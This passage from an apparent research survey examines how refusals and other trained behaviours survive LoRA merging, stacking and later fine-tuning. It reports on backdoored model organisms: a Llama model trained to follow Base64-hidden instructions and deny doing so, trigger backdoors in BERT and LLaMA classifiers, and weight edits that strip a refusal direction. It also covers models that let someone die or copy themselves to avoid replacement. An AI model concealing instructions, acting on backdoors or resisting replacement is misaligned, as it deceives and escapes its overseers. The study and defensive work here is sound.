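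Part of this gap could arise from comparing rates rather than log-odds. Suppose the narrow behaviour starts at 60% and the broad one at 30%, and merging lowers both by 1.5 on the log-odds scale. The same shift reduces them to 25% and 9%, so the narrow behaviour keeps 42% of its original rate and the broad one only 29%. Zhou and Rodolà varied the grader's cutoffs and found no reversal, but this does not rule out an effect of different starting rates. The practical warning holds either way, because developers see how often each behaviour occurs.

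How much of a behaviour survived merging also depended on the other adapter. Merging the medical adapter with the financial one in equal parts preserved 95% of the broad misalignment on Qwen and 92% on Llama. Each adapter had only half its strength, but both pushed the model towards the same broad behaviour. By the same reasoning, a refusal adapter should last better when merged with another adapter that encourages refusals than with one for claim letters.

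Merging separately trained adapters could not reproduce a behaviour that depended on joint training. The experiment used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. In 23.7% of cases, an oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks reached at most 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. Even the best weighted sum of the separate updates missed between 63% and 70% of the joint update, measured by squared norm. A model that must tell an honest claim letter from a fraudulent one may likewise need to be trained on letters and refusals together.

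Retention varied considerably with the merging rule. The next table shows the share of broad and trained behaviour left after mixing in 20% of a benign adapter.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-14B, broad / trained | Llama-3.1-8B, broad / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55% / 70% | 44% / 69% |
| DARE | 56% / 76% | 43% / 69% |
| DARE-TIES | 39% / 59% | 33% / 49% |
| TIES | 26% / 50% | 14% / 36% |

Trimming is probably not the main reason for the losses under TIES. On Qwen, keeping the largest quarter of the adapter's entries preserved 74% of the broad behaviour and 86% of the trained one, while keeping a random half preserved 1% and 7%. But removing half the entries at random also halves the update's strength unless the remaining entries are scaled up, as in DARE, so this loss may have the same cause as the loss after averaging.

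TIES sometimes comes last among merging methods, but it was the most reliable of five in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), where DARE did poorly. That study merged three candidate adapters for each question, each storing the contents of one research paper. A developer cannot choose a merging method for a refusal adapter based on results for another kind of behaviour.

### Predicting which adapters will survive

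In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that make an adapter easy to merge. They trained 824 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B, each on encyclopedia text about a question the model had answered incorrectly, and kept the 639 that corrected the answer. They then repeatedly merged each adapter with random sets of the others, mainly using KnOTS, and counted how often the merged model still gave the corrected answer.

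Adapters survived more often when the base model already gave the right answer almost as much probability as its top choice, and this was the best predictor of survival. The size of the update hardly predicted survival, with rank correlations of only 0.10 for its norm and 0.09 for its largest singular value.

The most durable adapters did about equally well whichever group the researchers merged them with, which suggests that mergeability is mostly a property of the adapter itself. This seems to contradict the strong partner effect that Zhou and Rodolà found. But adapters about unrelated facts, such as a singer's birthplace and a film's director, are unlikely to reinforce or counteract each other. The choice of partner may matter little in such cases, while a partner that strengthens or weakens the same behaviour can change the result completely.

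A second experiment used 81 task adapters for Mistral-7B, each with at least 99% accuracy before merging. Again, the tasks that the base model already did well scored higher after merging than the others. This is weaker evidence, because Rahamim and colleagues used plain accuracy without subtracting the base model's score, so a task could score well even if merging had erased its adapter's effect. The experiment on single facts avoids this problem because the base model had answered every question in it incorrectly.

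Training adapters for longer can also make them less suitable for merging. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained adapters on eight image-classification tasks for between 8 and 2,048 steps, at ranks from 16 to 256. Training past a certain point made the merged model less accurate, though the drop was smaller at higher ranks. If language models behave similarly, extra training meant to strengthen a refusal adapter could make it merge less well.

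### Damage to the base model, and faulty adapters

A merge can also harm abilities that none of the adapters was meant to change. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) combined four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. They tested school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

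| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

At half strength, the average of the three scores is 96% of the original, but the programming score is only 89% of its original. HumanEval, the programming test, has only 164 problems and a standard error of about 4 points, so this loss is uncertain, though the loss at full strength is much clearer.

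TIES looks good here and bad in the study by Zhou and Rodolà because the two experiments measured different things. Aharon and colleagues mostly measured whether the base model's abilities survived the adapters, and a rule that weakens the adapters helps preserve those abilities. Weakening these adapters could remove little benefit, since the mathematics adapter raised MATH-500 by only one point and the code adapter lowered HumanEval by three. A developer merging a refusal adapter needs to measure both the base model's abilities and the refusals, since a rule could preserve the model's mathematics by discarding the refusals.

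The adapters' separate effects can also explain the drop in GSM8K score, without any conflict between them. On their own, the mathematics and general-language adapters lowered the score by 4.7 and 5.3 points, the code adapter lowered it by about 2.2, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, and the full-strength merge lost 10.5. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the close match is partly luck, but scoring each adapter alone would still have predicted most of the loss.

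Before choosing these four, the researchers had found two faulty candidates. One "code" adapter had a total norm of 0.02, compared with 1.1 to 16.6 for the accepted adapters, and left the model practically unchanged. The other adapter's page listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3 as its base. Replacing two sound adapters with these two increased the merged model's drop in GSM8K score from 9.2 points to 21.7. Nearly all of the increase came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters lowered the score from 61.5% to 38.1%, while adding the near-zero adapter lowered it by only 0.3 points.

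The researchers attribute this damage to the wrong base version, but they did not test the Llama 3 adapter on Llama 3. The damage could also be due to the adapter's training data or to its norm, which was about 46, almost three times that of the largest accepted adapter.

Such faults are common among adapters found by searching. The researchers sampled 80 public adapters from search results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and only six passed both checks. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were labelled with a different base model and 11 had near-zero updates. Many of the mismatched adapters may work well on their own base model, so the low pass rate measures how often a search returns unsuitable adapters rather than how often adapters are broken.

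A quick comparison of outputs detects only one of these faults. On ten short prompts, the near-zero adapter gave the same outputs as the base model, but the Llama 3 adapter changed the model's predictions by a normal amount for a sound adapter. A developer therefore also has to check the base version in the configuration file. A near-zero refusal adapter would be especially misleading in a merging test, because it has no effect to begin with and so would harm no other ability and lose nothing in the merge.

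### Refusals after merging

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models from three chat models. They added either a mathematics adapter or a fine-tune with its refusals removed, using four merging methods at five strengths. They gave each merged model 400 plain harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two graders agreed. They also ran harder tests, which simulate a determined adversary, on selected models with 50 requests each. The table compares the original models with mathematics merges at a coefficient of 0.6, using the same 50 requests for both tests.

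| Chat model | Harmful answers to plain requests, before → after merging | Harmful answers in the harder test, before → after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% → 10% | 48% → 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% → 6% | 22% → 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 64% | 50% → 54% |

After merging, Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on plain requests, but Qwen gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Llama in the harder test. The original Qwen did even worse on that test, so the merge did not cause this weakness. The difference between plain and harder tests was more extreme for Gemma-2-9B. With the mathematics adapter, it answered only 2% of plain harmful requests but 60% in a different harder test, where the unmerged model had answered 64%.

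The numerical example of interference helps explain how the verdicts can differ. Models with refusal pushes of 2 and 1.1 both refuse a plain request, because both pushes exceed the threshold of 1. A harder test works against the refusal, so the model with the smaller margin stops refusing sooner. A merge could therefore remove much of the margin without changing the result on plain requests. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model can then begin a refusal reliably in ordinary conditions but have little protection once something disturbs that opening.

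The apparent safety gain on Qwen and Llama deserves little weight because inspection showed it was largely a scoring artefact, mostly in requests involving copyrighted text. The harder tests are also small, so the 28% for merged Qwen has a wide 95% interval, from 17% to 42%.

Which fine-tune the developer merged mattered more than the merging method. At a given strength, the four methods gave harmful-answer rates within 3.5 percentage points of each other. But merging in the fine-tune with its refusals removed raised the rate on plain requests from 20% to up to 61% on Qwen, and from 17% to up to 54% on Llama.

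Ma and colleagues also tried to detect dangerous updates from their weights alone, by measuring how much of each update lay in the directions that distinguish a chat model from a version without refusals. This share was 99% for the fine-tune they had merged and about 0.1% for the mathematics and code adapters. But another uncensored model, trained by a different method, also scored about 0.1%, and merging it into Qwen raised harmful answers to plain requests from 20% to 47%. As in the rank-1 example, an update can be almost orthogonal to the known refusal directions and still weaken refusals.

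These experiments tested refusals that the chat models already had, so they do not show how well refusals trained into a separate adapter survive a merge with a skill adapter.

Some developers merge a chat model with its own base model, the version from before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this to make models less overconfident, and checked safety with ToxiGen, a test of toxic language. Mixing in 10% of the base weights lowered Gemma-3-12B's score from 86.4 to 58.2, where higher is safer. The base model scored 43.2, so the merged model kept 35% of the safety gain from training. The same share of base weights preserved 94% to 98% of the gain in following instructions, depending on the merging method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below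 the base model's 60.3, which conflicts with the paper's argument that such a merge is always at least as safe as its base.

These results need cautious interpretation because Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pure base model to an equal mix, and more than half of the total difference appeared in the last tenth of the interpolation. That jump could reflect a real threshold or a change in how the test reads the model's answers. The experiment also interpolated all the weights and did not measure refusals. It gives a good reason to test the effect of mixing in even a little of the base model, but it doesn't show how many refusals would be lost. Developers also use merging to restore safety after fine-tuning.

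Adapters that are harmless on their own can be made harmful together, so developers must test the combination itself.

### Stacking adapters one after another

Stacking means adding adapters in sequence, and the outcome depends on how each was trained. If two developers each train an adapter on the same base model without the other's adapter present, the order of adding them makes no difference, because ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ = ΔW₂ + ΔW₁.

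The insurer could instead train its adapter with the refusal adapter active but frozen. The loss is then computed on W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, the model that customers will use, so the new adapter can correct for any effect of the refusal adapter on the claim letters. But it can do so by cancelling refusals, and the loss does not penalise this unless the training data includes harmful requests. Only the adapter trained last is fitted to the final model, because the earlier one was trained before the other was added.

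The order also makes the newer adapter depend on the older one. If the company later removes the refusal adapter, rescales it or releases an improved version, the insurer's adapter will run on a different model from the one it was trained on. The insurer would then have to retest both its letters and the refusals.

In the study of cue following, Gemma's frozen adapter kept its effect through this kind of training, apart from the drift also seen in the control. The training was short and general, so a longer run or a more closely related task could weaken the effect more.

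The strength of each adapter needs to be tested separately. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) combined a domain adapter, trained on the language of well-drilling reports, with a task adapter for answering questions about them. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the domain adapter at a scale of 0.2 or 0.3 improved the answers. Larger scales reduced the benefit, and at 0.9 the model did about as well as with no adapters. On another model, the domain adapter did not help at any scale.

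As the number of adapters grows, no single scaling coefficient can keep each adapter near full strength without changing the weights too much overall. If N updates are orthogonal and have equal norm, their sum at full strength has √N times the norm of one update, so four adapters together move the weights twice as far as any one of them alone. Averaging reduces the total to 1/√N of one update's norm, but leaves each adapter with only 1/N of its strength, or a quarter for four adapters.

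*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* found both problems. Adding three adapters at full strength made performance collapse. Dividing each A and B matrix by √3, which reduces each product to a third, recovered most of the lost performance. In another test, the researchers merged between one and five adapters with TIES, choosing exactly those that held the documents needed for the question. The answers were best with one adapter and got worse with each addition, even though every adapter contained relevant information.

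*HydraOpt* (2025) reports a similar drop in performance from combining five adapters trained for different applications on Llama-3.2-1B. Task arithmetic, the best existing method in that comparison, lowered average performance by 13.2%. Aharon and colleagues added adapters one at a time and tested the base model's mathematics on GSM8K after each addition. At full strength, the score fell from 70.7% to 68.5% with one adapter, 65.1% with two, 62.9% with three and 61.5% with four. At half strength, it stayed between 68.3% and 70.7%. They added the adapters in only one order, so the size of each drop reflects which adapter came next as well as how many were already there.

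## Further fine-tuning: how fast a trained behaviour fades

Some months after launch, the insurer trains its model on a new batch of claim letters, this time without adding a second adapter or changing the number format. The model's refusals can fade even though the letters have nothing to do with crime, because the training steps aim only to lower the loss on the letters.

### Why unrelated data can displace a behaviour

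The company trained the model to refuse using data that included harmful requests. If a training step weakened refusals, the loss on those examples rose and later steps restored them. The insurer's data contain no harmful requests, so fine-tuning on them no longer makes this correction.

As with rounding errors, how much these weight changes affect the loss on the refusal examples depends on its slope and curvature. Once the behaviour is fully trained in, the slope is close to zero, so small changes do little harm, and the harm grows with the square of the distance the weights move. Rounding errors are scattered in many directions, but training can push the weights the same way for hundreds of steps.

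The letters affect refusals because both use the same weights. Training on one input x to a layer changes the layer's matrix by −ηuxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and u is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For any other input x′, the output then moves by

−η(x·x′)u.

In the earlier example with two numbers, a harmful request was (1, 0), the push towards refusal was 2, and the model refused whenever the push exceeded 1. Suppose a claim letter reaches the layer as (0.6, 0.8), which has an overlap of 0.6 with the harmful request. If each training step moves the letter's output 0.01 away from refusal, it also moves the harmful request's output 0.006 in the same direction. At step 150 the push is 1.1 and the model still refuses, but by step 167 the push has fallen below 1 and the model complies.

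A behaviour should therefore last longer if it starts with a wide margin and if the inputs that trigger it have little in common with the later data. It should also last longer if the answers in that data don't contradict it. Training on plain answers directly removes a habit of flattering the user, because every plain answer contradicts that habit, whereas ordinary data neither contradict nor support a behaviour tied to a rare trigger.

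How much the model still has to learn from the new data also matters. Once it predicts the letters well, u is close to zero and the weights nearly stop moving, but answers in an unfamiliar style keep u large for longer. A behaviour may also be harder to displace if it follows from other things the model has learned, because later training would have to disturb those too.

### A hidden instruction that 500 examples erased

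Basani, Tan and Li (June 2026) tested a model organism built from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It had been trained with an adapter to carry out instructions hidden in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and to deny this when asked. For example, one hidden instruction was to answer in Polish. On 176 test prompts with a hidden instruction, the model followed the instruction about 81% of the time and admitted to it less than 1% of the time.

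The researchers then trained the model on ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers. After 500 examples, it followed only about 8% of the hidden instructions, and this rate had not recovered after 4,000. Retention was about 10% if a model without the earlier training would follow none of the hidden instructions. The researchers don't report that baseline rate, and if it is above zero, retention was even lower.

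The table collects their results for several behaviours. The two kinds of honesty training in it teach a model to admit false statements.

| Installed behaviour | Later training | Rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction, Llama-3.3-70B | 500 Alpaca examples | 81.8% → 8.0% |
| Hidden instruction, Llama-3.3-70B | 4,000 examples of general honesty training | 81.8% → 12.5% |
| Hidden instruction, folded into Llama-3.1-8B | Self-report training in a fresh adapter | 29.0% → 5.1% |
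| Flattery, installed with synthetic documents | Self-report training | 88% → 0% |
| False belief about an Olympic winner, Qwen model with 35 billion weights | Alpaca examples | 77% → 29% |

The sharp fall in the first row may be partly because the behaviour takes three steps: the model has to notice the hidden text, decode it and act on it while answering the visible question. If each step works 93% of the time, the whole behaviour works about 80% of the time. Lowering each step to 43% reduces that to 8%, so moderate damage to every step looks like near-total loss of the behaviour.

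However, a simpler model organism also failed. The researchers had trained it never to write the word "smile", but after further training on 4,000 Alpaca examples it wrote the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw it out. Losing the ability to decode Base64 cannot explain this failure. The researchers give no score for this organism before the Alpaca training, so we don't know how much of the trained behaviour it retained.

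Raising the adapter's rank from 8 to 256 did not prevent the collapse on Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers raised the later adapter's rank at the same time, so the experiment does not show whether a behaviour trained into a higher-rank adapter would last longer if the later adapter's rank stayed fixed. Merging the first adapter into the model and training a new one did not preserve the behaviour either, even though the weights that held it were then frozen.

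The false belief lasted better than the hidden instruction. The model was trained on documents about the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won gold at the 2024 Olympics, and it came to believe the claim whether the documents affirmed or denied it. Belief in the version trained on denials fell from 75% to 31%, almost the same as in the version trained on affirmations. One possible explanation is that the false belief altered knowledge the model already had, whereas the hidden instruction was an isolated addition that didn't help predict Alpaca answers. The two behaviours were also trained into different base models, which could account for the gap by itself. The belief test used 48 questions, and the flattery test only 25.

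### Confessions to instructions the model had ignored

This experiment's original purpose was to test whether training could make a deceptive model honest. In half of the self-report training examples, the assistant answers a factual question wrongly and then admits the error when asked, and in the other half it answers correctly and says so. Judged only by how often the model confessed, the method worked very well on the 70-billion-weight model, raising the confession rate from 0.56% to 58.5%.

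Meanwhile, the rate at which the model followed hidden instructions had fallen to 8% (14 of 176 prompts). It confessed on 103 of the 176, so at least 89 of its confessions were about an instruction it had not carried out. It also confessed on 62 of the 224 prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

Many of these confessions repeated phrases from the honesty training, such as an admission that the previous answer was untrue. The model had learned to admit errors when questioned, and evaluators could easily mistake this for revealing a hidden goal. To avoid this, they need to score the behaviour and the confession in the same conversation and count only confessions to instructions that the model followed.

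### Whether it matters who wrote the later answers

One objection to these results is that Alpaca answers differ greatly from what a modern chat model would write, so the weights must change a lot to imitate them. A behaviour might survive training on the same prompts if the model had written the answers itself.

The original training data weakens this objection, because it included 430,000 examples of unrelated Alpaca chat alongside 43,000 examples with hidden instructions and 5,000 denials. The model should have learned the style before the later training began, unless different writers produced the two sets of answers.

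De la Fuente and Conmy came closer to testing the objection. The 88% loss in Qwen3-32B came from training the model on its own answers, so a behaviour can still fade when the training answers are in the model's own style.

But these answers seem to have come from the original Qwen, so training on them teaches the changed model to write like the original, which did not have the behaviour. A fairer test would use answers written by the model after the install. Those would contain any traces the behaviour leaves on ordinary prompts, and training on them would change the model little.

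### Midtraining and replay

Qwen learned the behaviour in that experiment from nearly 10,000 answers in which Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, applied a philosophy of impermanence to a wide range of prompts. The training was meant to make Qwen less inclined to protect its own interests through actions such as letting someone die or copying itself elsewhere to avoid replacement.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) released two versions of this model in *Model Spec Midtraining*. One was only fine-tuned on answers. The other first went through midtraining, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss the principles it will later learn to apply. De la Fuente and Conmy then gave both versions the same further training on generic examples. At their worst points, the midtrained version had lost 39% of its effect and the other had lost 88%.

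This could mean that the documents tie the behaviour to a wider body of knowledge, which ordinary training doesn't change, or that more training on the same theme gives a wider margin. Both curves come from a single seed, and the two figures describe the worst checkpoint of each run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Measurements can also drift between scoring sessions. In another comparison from the same project, a gap of 8.3 percentage points shrank to 0.2 when the researchers scored both models in one session.

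They also tested replay by mixing 2,956 generic prompts, answered by the original Qwen, into the Claude-written examples. The replay examples made up about 23% of the mix. In the table, "harmful choices" is the average of the murder and escape rates, and GPQA is the science test.

| Training | GPQA | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude-written answers only | 48% | 2–3% |
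| Replay mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| Replay added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in replay from the start and adding it afterwards both restored the model's ability, but only mixing from the start kept the behaviour. Adding replay afterwards left at most about a ninth of the installed effect, and possibly none. The result for mixing is an average over three seeds, while the result for later replay comes from an older, separate run, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

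The order matters because, when the two kinds of data are mixed, any step that damages the behaviour raises the loss on the Claude-written examples, so training has to find weights that suit both. Replay that comes later is just another round of benign fine-tuning.

Mixing in ordinary examples should also make later training less destructive, because a model that already predicts ordinary answers well has little left to learn from more of them. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the behaviour survived better after an install with replay, and that how well it survived depended on the choice of replay prompts, though they treat these comparisons as suggestive. But the hidden-instruction model lost its trained behaviour within 500 more ordinary examples, even though it had already seen nine times as many ordinary examples as special ones.

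### Continuing the adapter, or training something new

De la Fuente and Conmy also started from one installed behaviour and varied how the later training changed the weights. Continuing to train the original adapter eroded the behaviour more than folding that adapter into the model and training a new one, and more than full fine-tuning. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for adapters and 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, so the ranking might change at other rates.

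The adapter's structure offers a likely reason. When a training step on input x changes B, the adapter's output for another input x′ moves by

−ηs²(Ax·Ax′)u.

In a continued adapter, Ax′ is already large for inputs x′ that call for the installed behaviour. Training on the new data has to use the same r directions, and every change to B also affects the old behaviour. A fresh adapter starts with a random A, which is not tuned to those inputs. It can still learn to counteract the behaviour, as happened with the folded Llama-3.1-8B model.

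In the Qwen project, behaviours installed with an adapter survived a matched round of later training about as well as those installed with full fine-tuning. Most of the project's curves have only one seed, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Across fifteen simpler backdoors, those installed with full fine-tuning lasted longer than those installed with an adapter.

### Backdoors that clean training leaves in place

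Some trained behaviours survive later training almost unchanged. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied backdoors in text classifiers built from BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. A backdoor makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a trigger, which here was either the rare token "mn" or a fixed sentence about a 3D movie. The researchers installed each backdoor by full fine-tuning with 1,500 poisoned examples from a related task, until it worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. They then trained the model on clean data from the target task, using either an adapter or full fine-tuning.

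The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs on which the backdoor still worked, first for the token and then for the sentence. The tasks are judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and customer reviews (CR), and recognizing grammatical sentences (CoLA).

| Model | Later training | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Adapter | 99.7 / 100 | 92.6 / 84.2 | 100 / 100 |
| BERT | Full fine-tuning | 77.6 / 68.2 | 43.2 / 27.7 | 99.6 / 100 |
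| RoBERTa | Adapter | 99.7 / 87.1 | 99.9 / 98.8 | 100 / 99.8 |
| RoBERTa | Full fine-tuning | 13.8 / 9.4 | 46.1 / 20.3 | 99.9 / 98.3 |
| LLaMA | Adapter | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA | Full fine-tuning | 33.7 / 14.2 | 99.6 / 90.2 | 100 / 100 |

After adapter training, every backdoor still worked at least 84% of the time. Full fine-tuning removed most of the effect in some cases but almost none on CoLA, so changing every weight does not always remove a backdoor.

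The usual explanation is that a low-rank update has too few directions to overwrite the backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the update matter more. On a triggered input, the frozen weights favour the wrong label and the adapter has to outweigh them. In their simplified model, a linear classifier, this happens once the adapter's scale s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

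Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the frozen weights and of the update, which measure the strongest effect each can have on an input of fixed length. The number ρ_bd describes how much of the frozen weights' strength the backdoor uses, and ρ_eff how much the update favours the correct label after allowing for its response to the trigger. (The paper assumes only a minimum for the backdoor's strength, but the threshold is valid only if ρ_bd is its actual strength.)

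In the trained BERT and RoBERTa models, σ_Δ was far below σ_pre. When the researchers scaled up a finished LLaMA adapter, the backdoor stayed near full strength at moderate scales and then collapsed, as the formula predicts, but at a scale of 128 the model also became less accurate on clean inputs. Their method, RoRA, keeps the low rank, discourages overlap with the frozen weights' main directions and scales up the update after training. It reduced the token backdoor's success rate on SST-2 from 99.7% to 7.5% in BERT and from 100% to 2.3% in LLaMA, so low rank alone cannot explain why these backdoors survive. RoRA was much less effective against the sentence trigger on CoLA, which still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

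Luong and Chen also suggest that the adapters learned little because the models could already do most of the task. BERT and RoBERTa were 76% to 86% accurate before any clean training, which fits the idea that a small loss barely changes the weights. The explanation does not fit LLaMA on SST-2, which started at 51%, about chance. Its adapter raised accuracy to about 95%, yet the backdoor remained at 100%.

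For both these backdoors and the hidden instruction in the folded Llama model, the weights holding the behaviour stayed frozen and the later data did not contain the trigger. The backdoors lasted but the hidden instruction mostly vanished, so freezing the old weights does not by itself determine whether a behaviour lasts. A classifier's backdoor only has to change a choice between two labels, which is far less demanding than decoding and following an instruction.

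### An intact edit and a lost behaviour

A behaviour can also disappear while the weight change that produced it remains. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights directly, without training. They found a direction d in the models' internal activations that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. They then removed this direction from the matrices that write to those activations:

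W′ = W − ddᵀW.

For two of the models, the researchers removed only part of the direction, varying the strength by layer. The edit makes a model comply with harmful requests. In a second experiment, a similar edit strengthened a direction for short answers. The researchers then trained all the weights of the edited models further and measured the average over the five models at each stage.

| Measure | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
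|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Answer length, tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect on average, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. Yet training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit. The models still wrote almost nothing along the old refusal direction, so they must have carried the signal to refuse in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

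Here the installed behaviour was harmful, so losing it made the models safer, but refusals could be lost in the same way. A developer could find the refusal adapter's update almost intact in the merged weights of a model that no longer refuses.

Adjusting for the control runs changes some of the retention estimates. In SOLAR-10.7B, the edit kept about 0.30 of its effect on refusals. Further fine-tuning raised the edited model's refusal rate from 0.04 to 0.62, slightly above the original 0.60, which without a control would look like a complete loss. The same fine-tuning raised the unedited model's rate to 0.79, so adjusted retention is (0.62 − 0.79) / (0.04 − 0.60). For short answers after reinforcement learning, retention falls from 1.03, or no apparent loss, to 0.77 after subtracting the drift in the unedited models, which also became briefer, averaging 95.9 tokens.

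### When the later training is reinforcement learning

The refusal edit lost most of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and almost none under reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the datasets and settings also differed. Still, there is good reason to expect the two methods to affect a trained behaviour differently.

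Supervised fine-tuning can teach an answer that the model would never have written itself. Reinforcement learning, in its basic form, moves the weights along the average of

(R − b) ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, R is its score and b is a typical score for that prompt. An answer that the model never writes contributes nothing. In the supervised data, about one example in 1,000 was a refusal. If one reinforcement-learning prompt in 1,000 was harmful and the edited model refused 6% of these, only 6 answers in 100,000 were refusals that a high score could reinforce. Low scores for compliance also push against the edit, but they do not tell the model what to write instead.

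The formula also implies that reinforcement learning does not, on average, make a behaviour more or less frequent if the behaviour doesn't affect the score, apart from side effects through shared weights. Supervised training, by contrast, moves the behaviour's frequency towards its frequency in the data. If the insurer used reinforcement learning with a grader that checked only the facts in each letter, a polite closing line could survive, whereas supervised training on letters without that line would remove it.

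A behaviour that lowers reward is much less likely to last through further training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handles requests for prescription refills. Supervised training had taught it to ask an average of 2.8 questions before deciding. Reinforcement learning raised its overall reward but reduced the average to 1.3 questions and its score on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. A variant that assigned credit to individual steps scored 0.205 on high-risk cases at an early checkpoint but only 0.043 at the end. One safety measure stayed at its maximum throughout, so it did not reveal the decline.

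Results are mixed for models trained on documents before reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effects of training on documents about well-behaved AI systems persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same kind of documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another on as many in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

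On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the earlier study. On conversations, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. The documents may never have influenced behaviour on tasks so distant from them, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning erased an effect.

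Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found more lasting benefits in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants it to follow, then on several kinds of chat data, and then with reinforcement learning. The models continued to improve and kept their advantage over a version trained without the documents. This reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, though, so it supported what the documents had taught. The experiment shows that the two kinds of training add up, but it gives little evidence about whether the effect would last if the reward concerned only speed or accuracy. De la Fuente and Conmy list as an open question whether the behaviours they had trained in would survive reinforcement learning focused on capabilities.

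Behaviours trained by reinforcement learning can also fade under later supervised training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train refusals into Mistral and Qwen models, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The models had passed the same safety evaluations before fine-tuning, but how well their safety scores held up as they moved away from their starting point depended on which reinforcement learning objective had been used.

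Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, devoted 5% of a reinforcement-learning run to training traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training without this data. After further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model trained on these traits lost less of its good behaviour in their tests. They did not train the same traits by supervised fine-tuning, so the advantage could come from the data rather than from reinforcement learning.

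## What adapters and full fine-tuning forget over a sequence of tasks

The insurer may later train its model on policy summaries, then on fraud reports, then on another year's letters. Researchers call this continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another, usually without the data from the earlier ones. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, where learning a new task destroys much of what the model could do before.

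Studies of such sequences usually report average forgetting, which is the drop in a task's score from just after training on it to the end of the sequence, averaged over every task except the last. Unlike retention, this measure has no floor. A model that never learned a task has nothing to forget, so it gets a perfect result of 0.

### Why one round can mislead

A method that forgets less after one round of training can forget more after six. Suppose a model loses 6 points of an old ability in the first round of full fine-tuning but only 2 in each later round, because new tasks reuse features that training has already changed. Suppose also that with adapters it loses 3 points in every round, because each new adapter adds directions of its own. After six rounds, the model has lost 18 points with adapters and 16 with full fine-tuning.

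Studies of a single round of fine-tuning usually test whether a model keeps abilities from pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. Studies of a sequence tend to test tasks that the model learned in earlier rounds of fine-tuning, from far less data. Refusals that a company has trained into a model are closer to these fine-tuned tasks than to abilities from pretraining.

### Learning less and forgetting less

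Most of this debate starts from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, and separately on much smaller sets of questions and answers in each field. They used adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for both the adapters and full fine-tuning.

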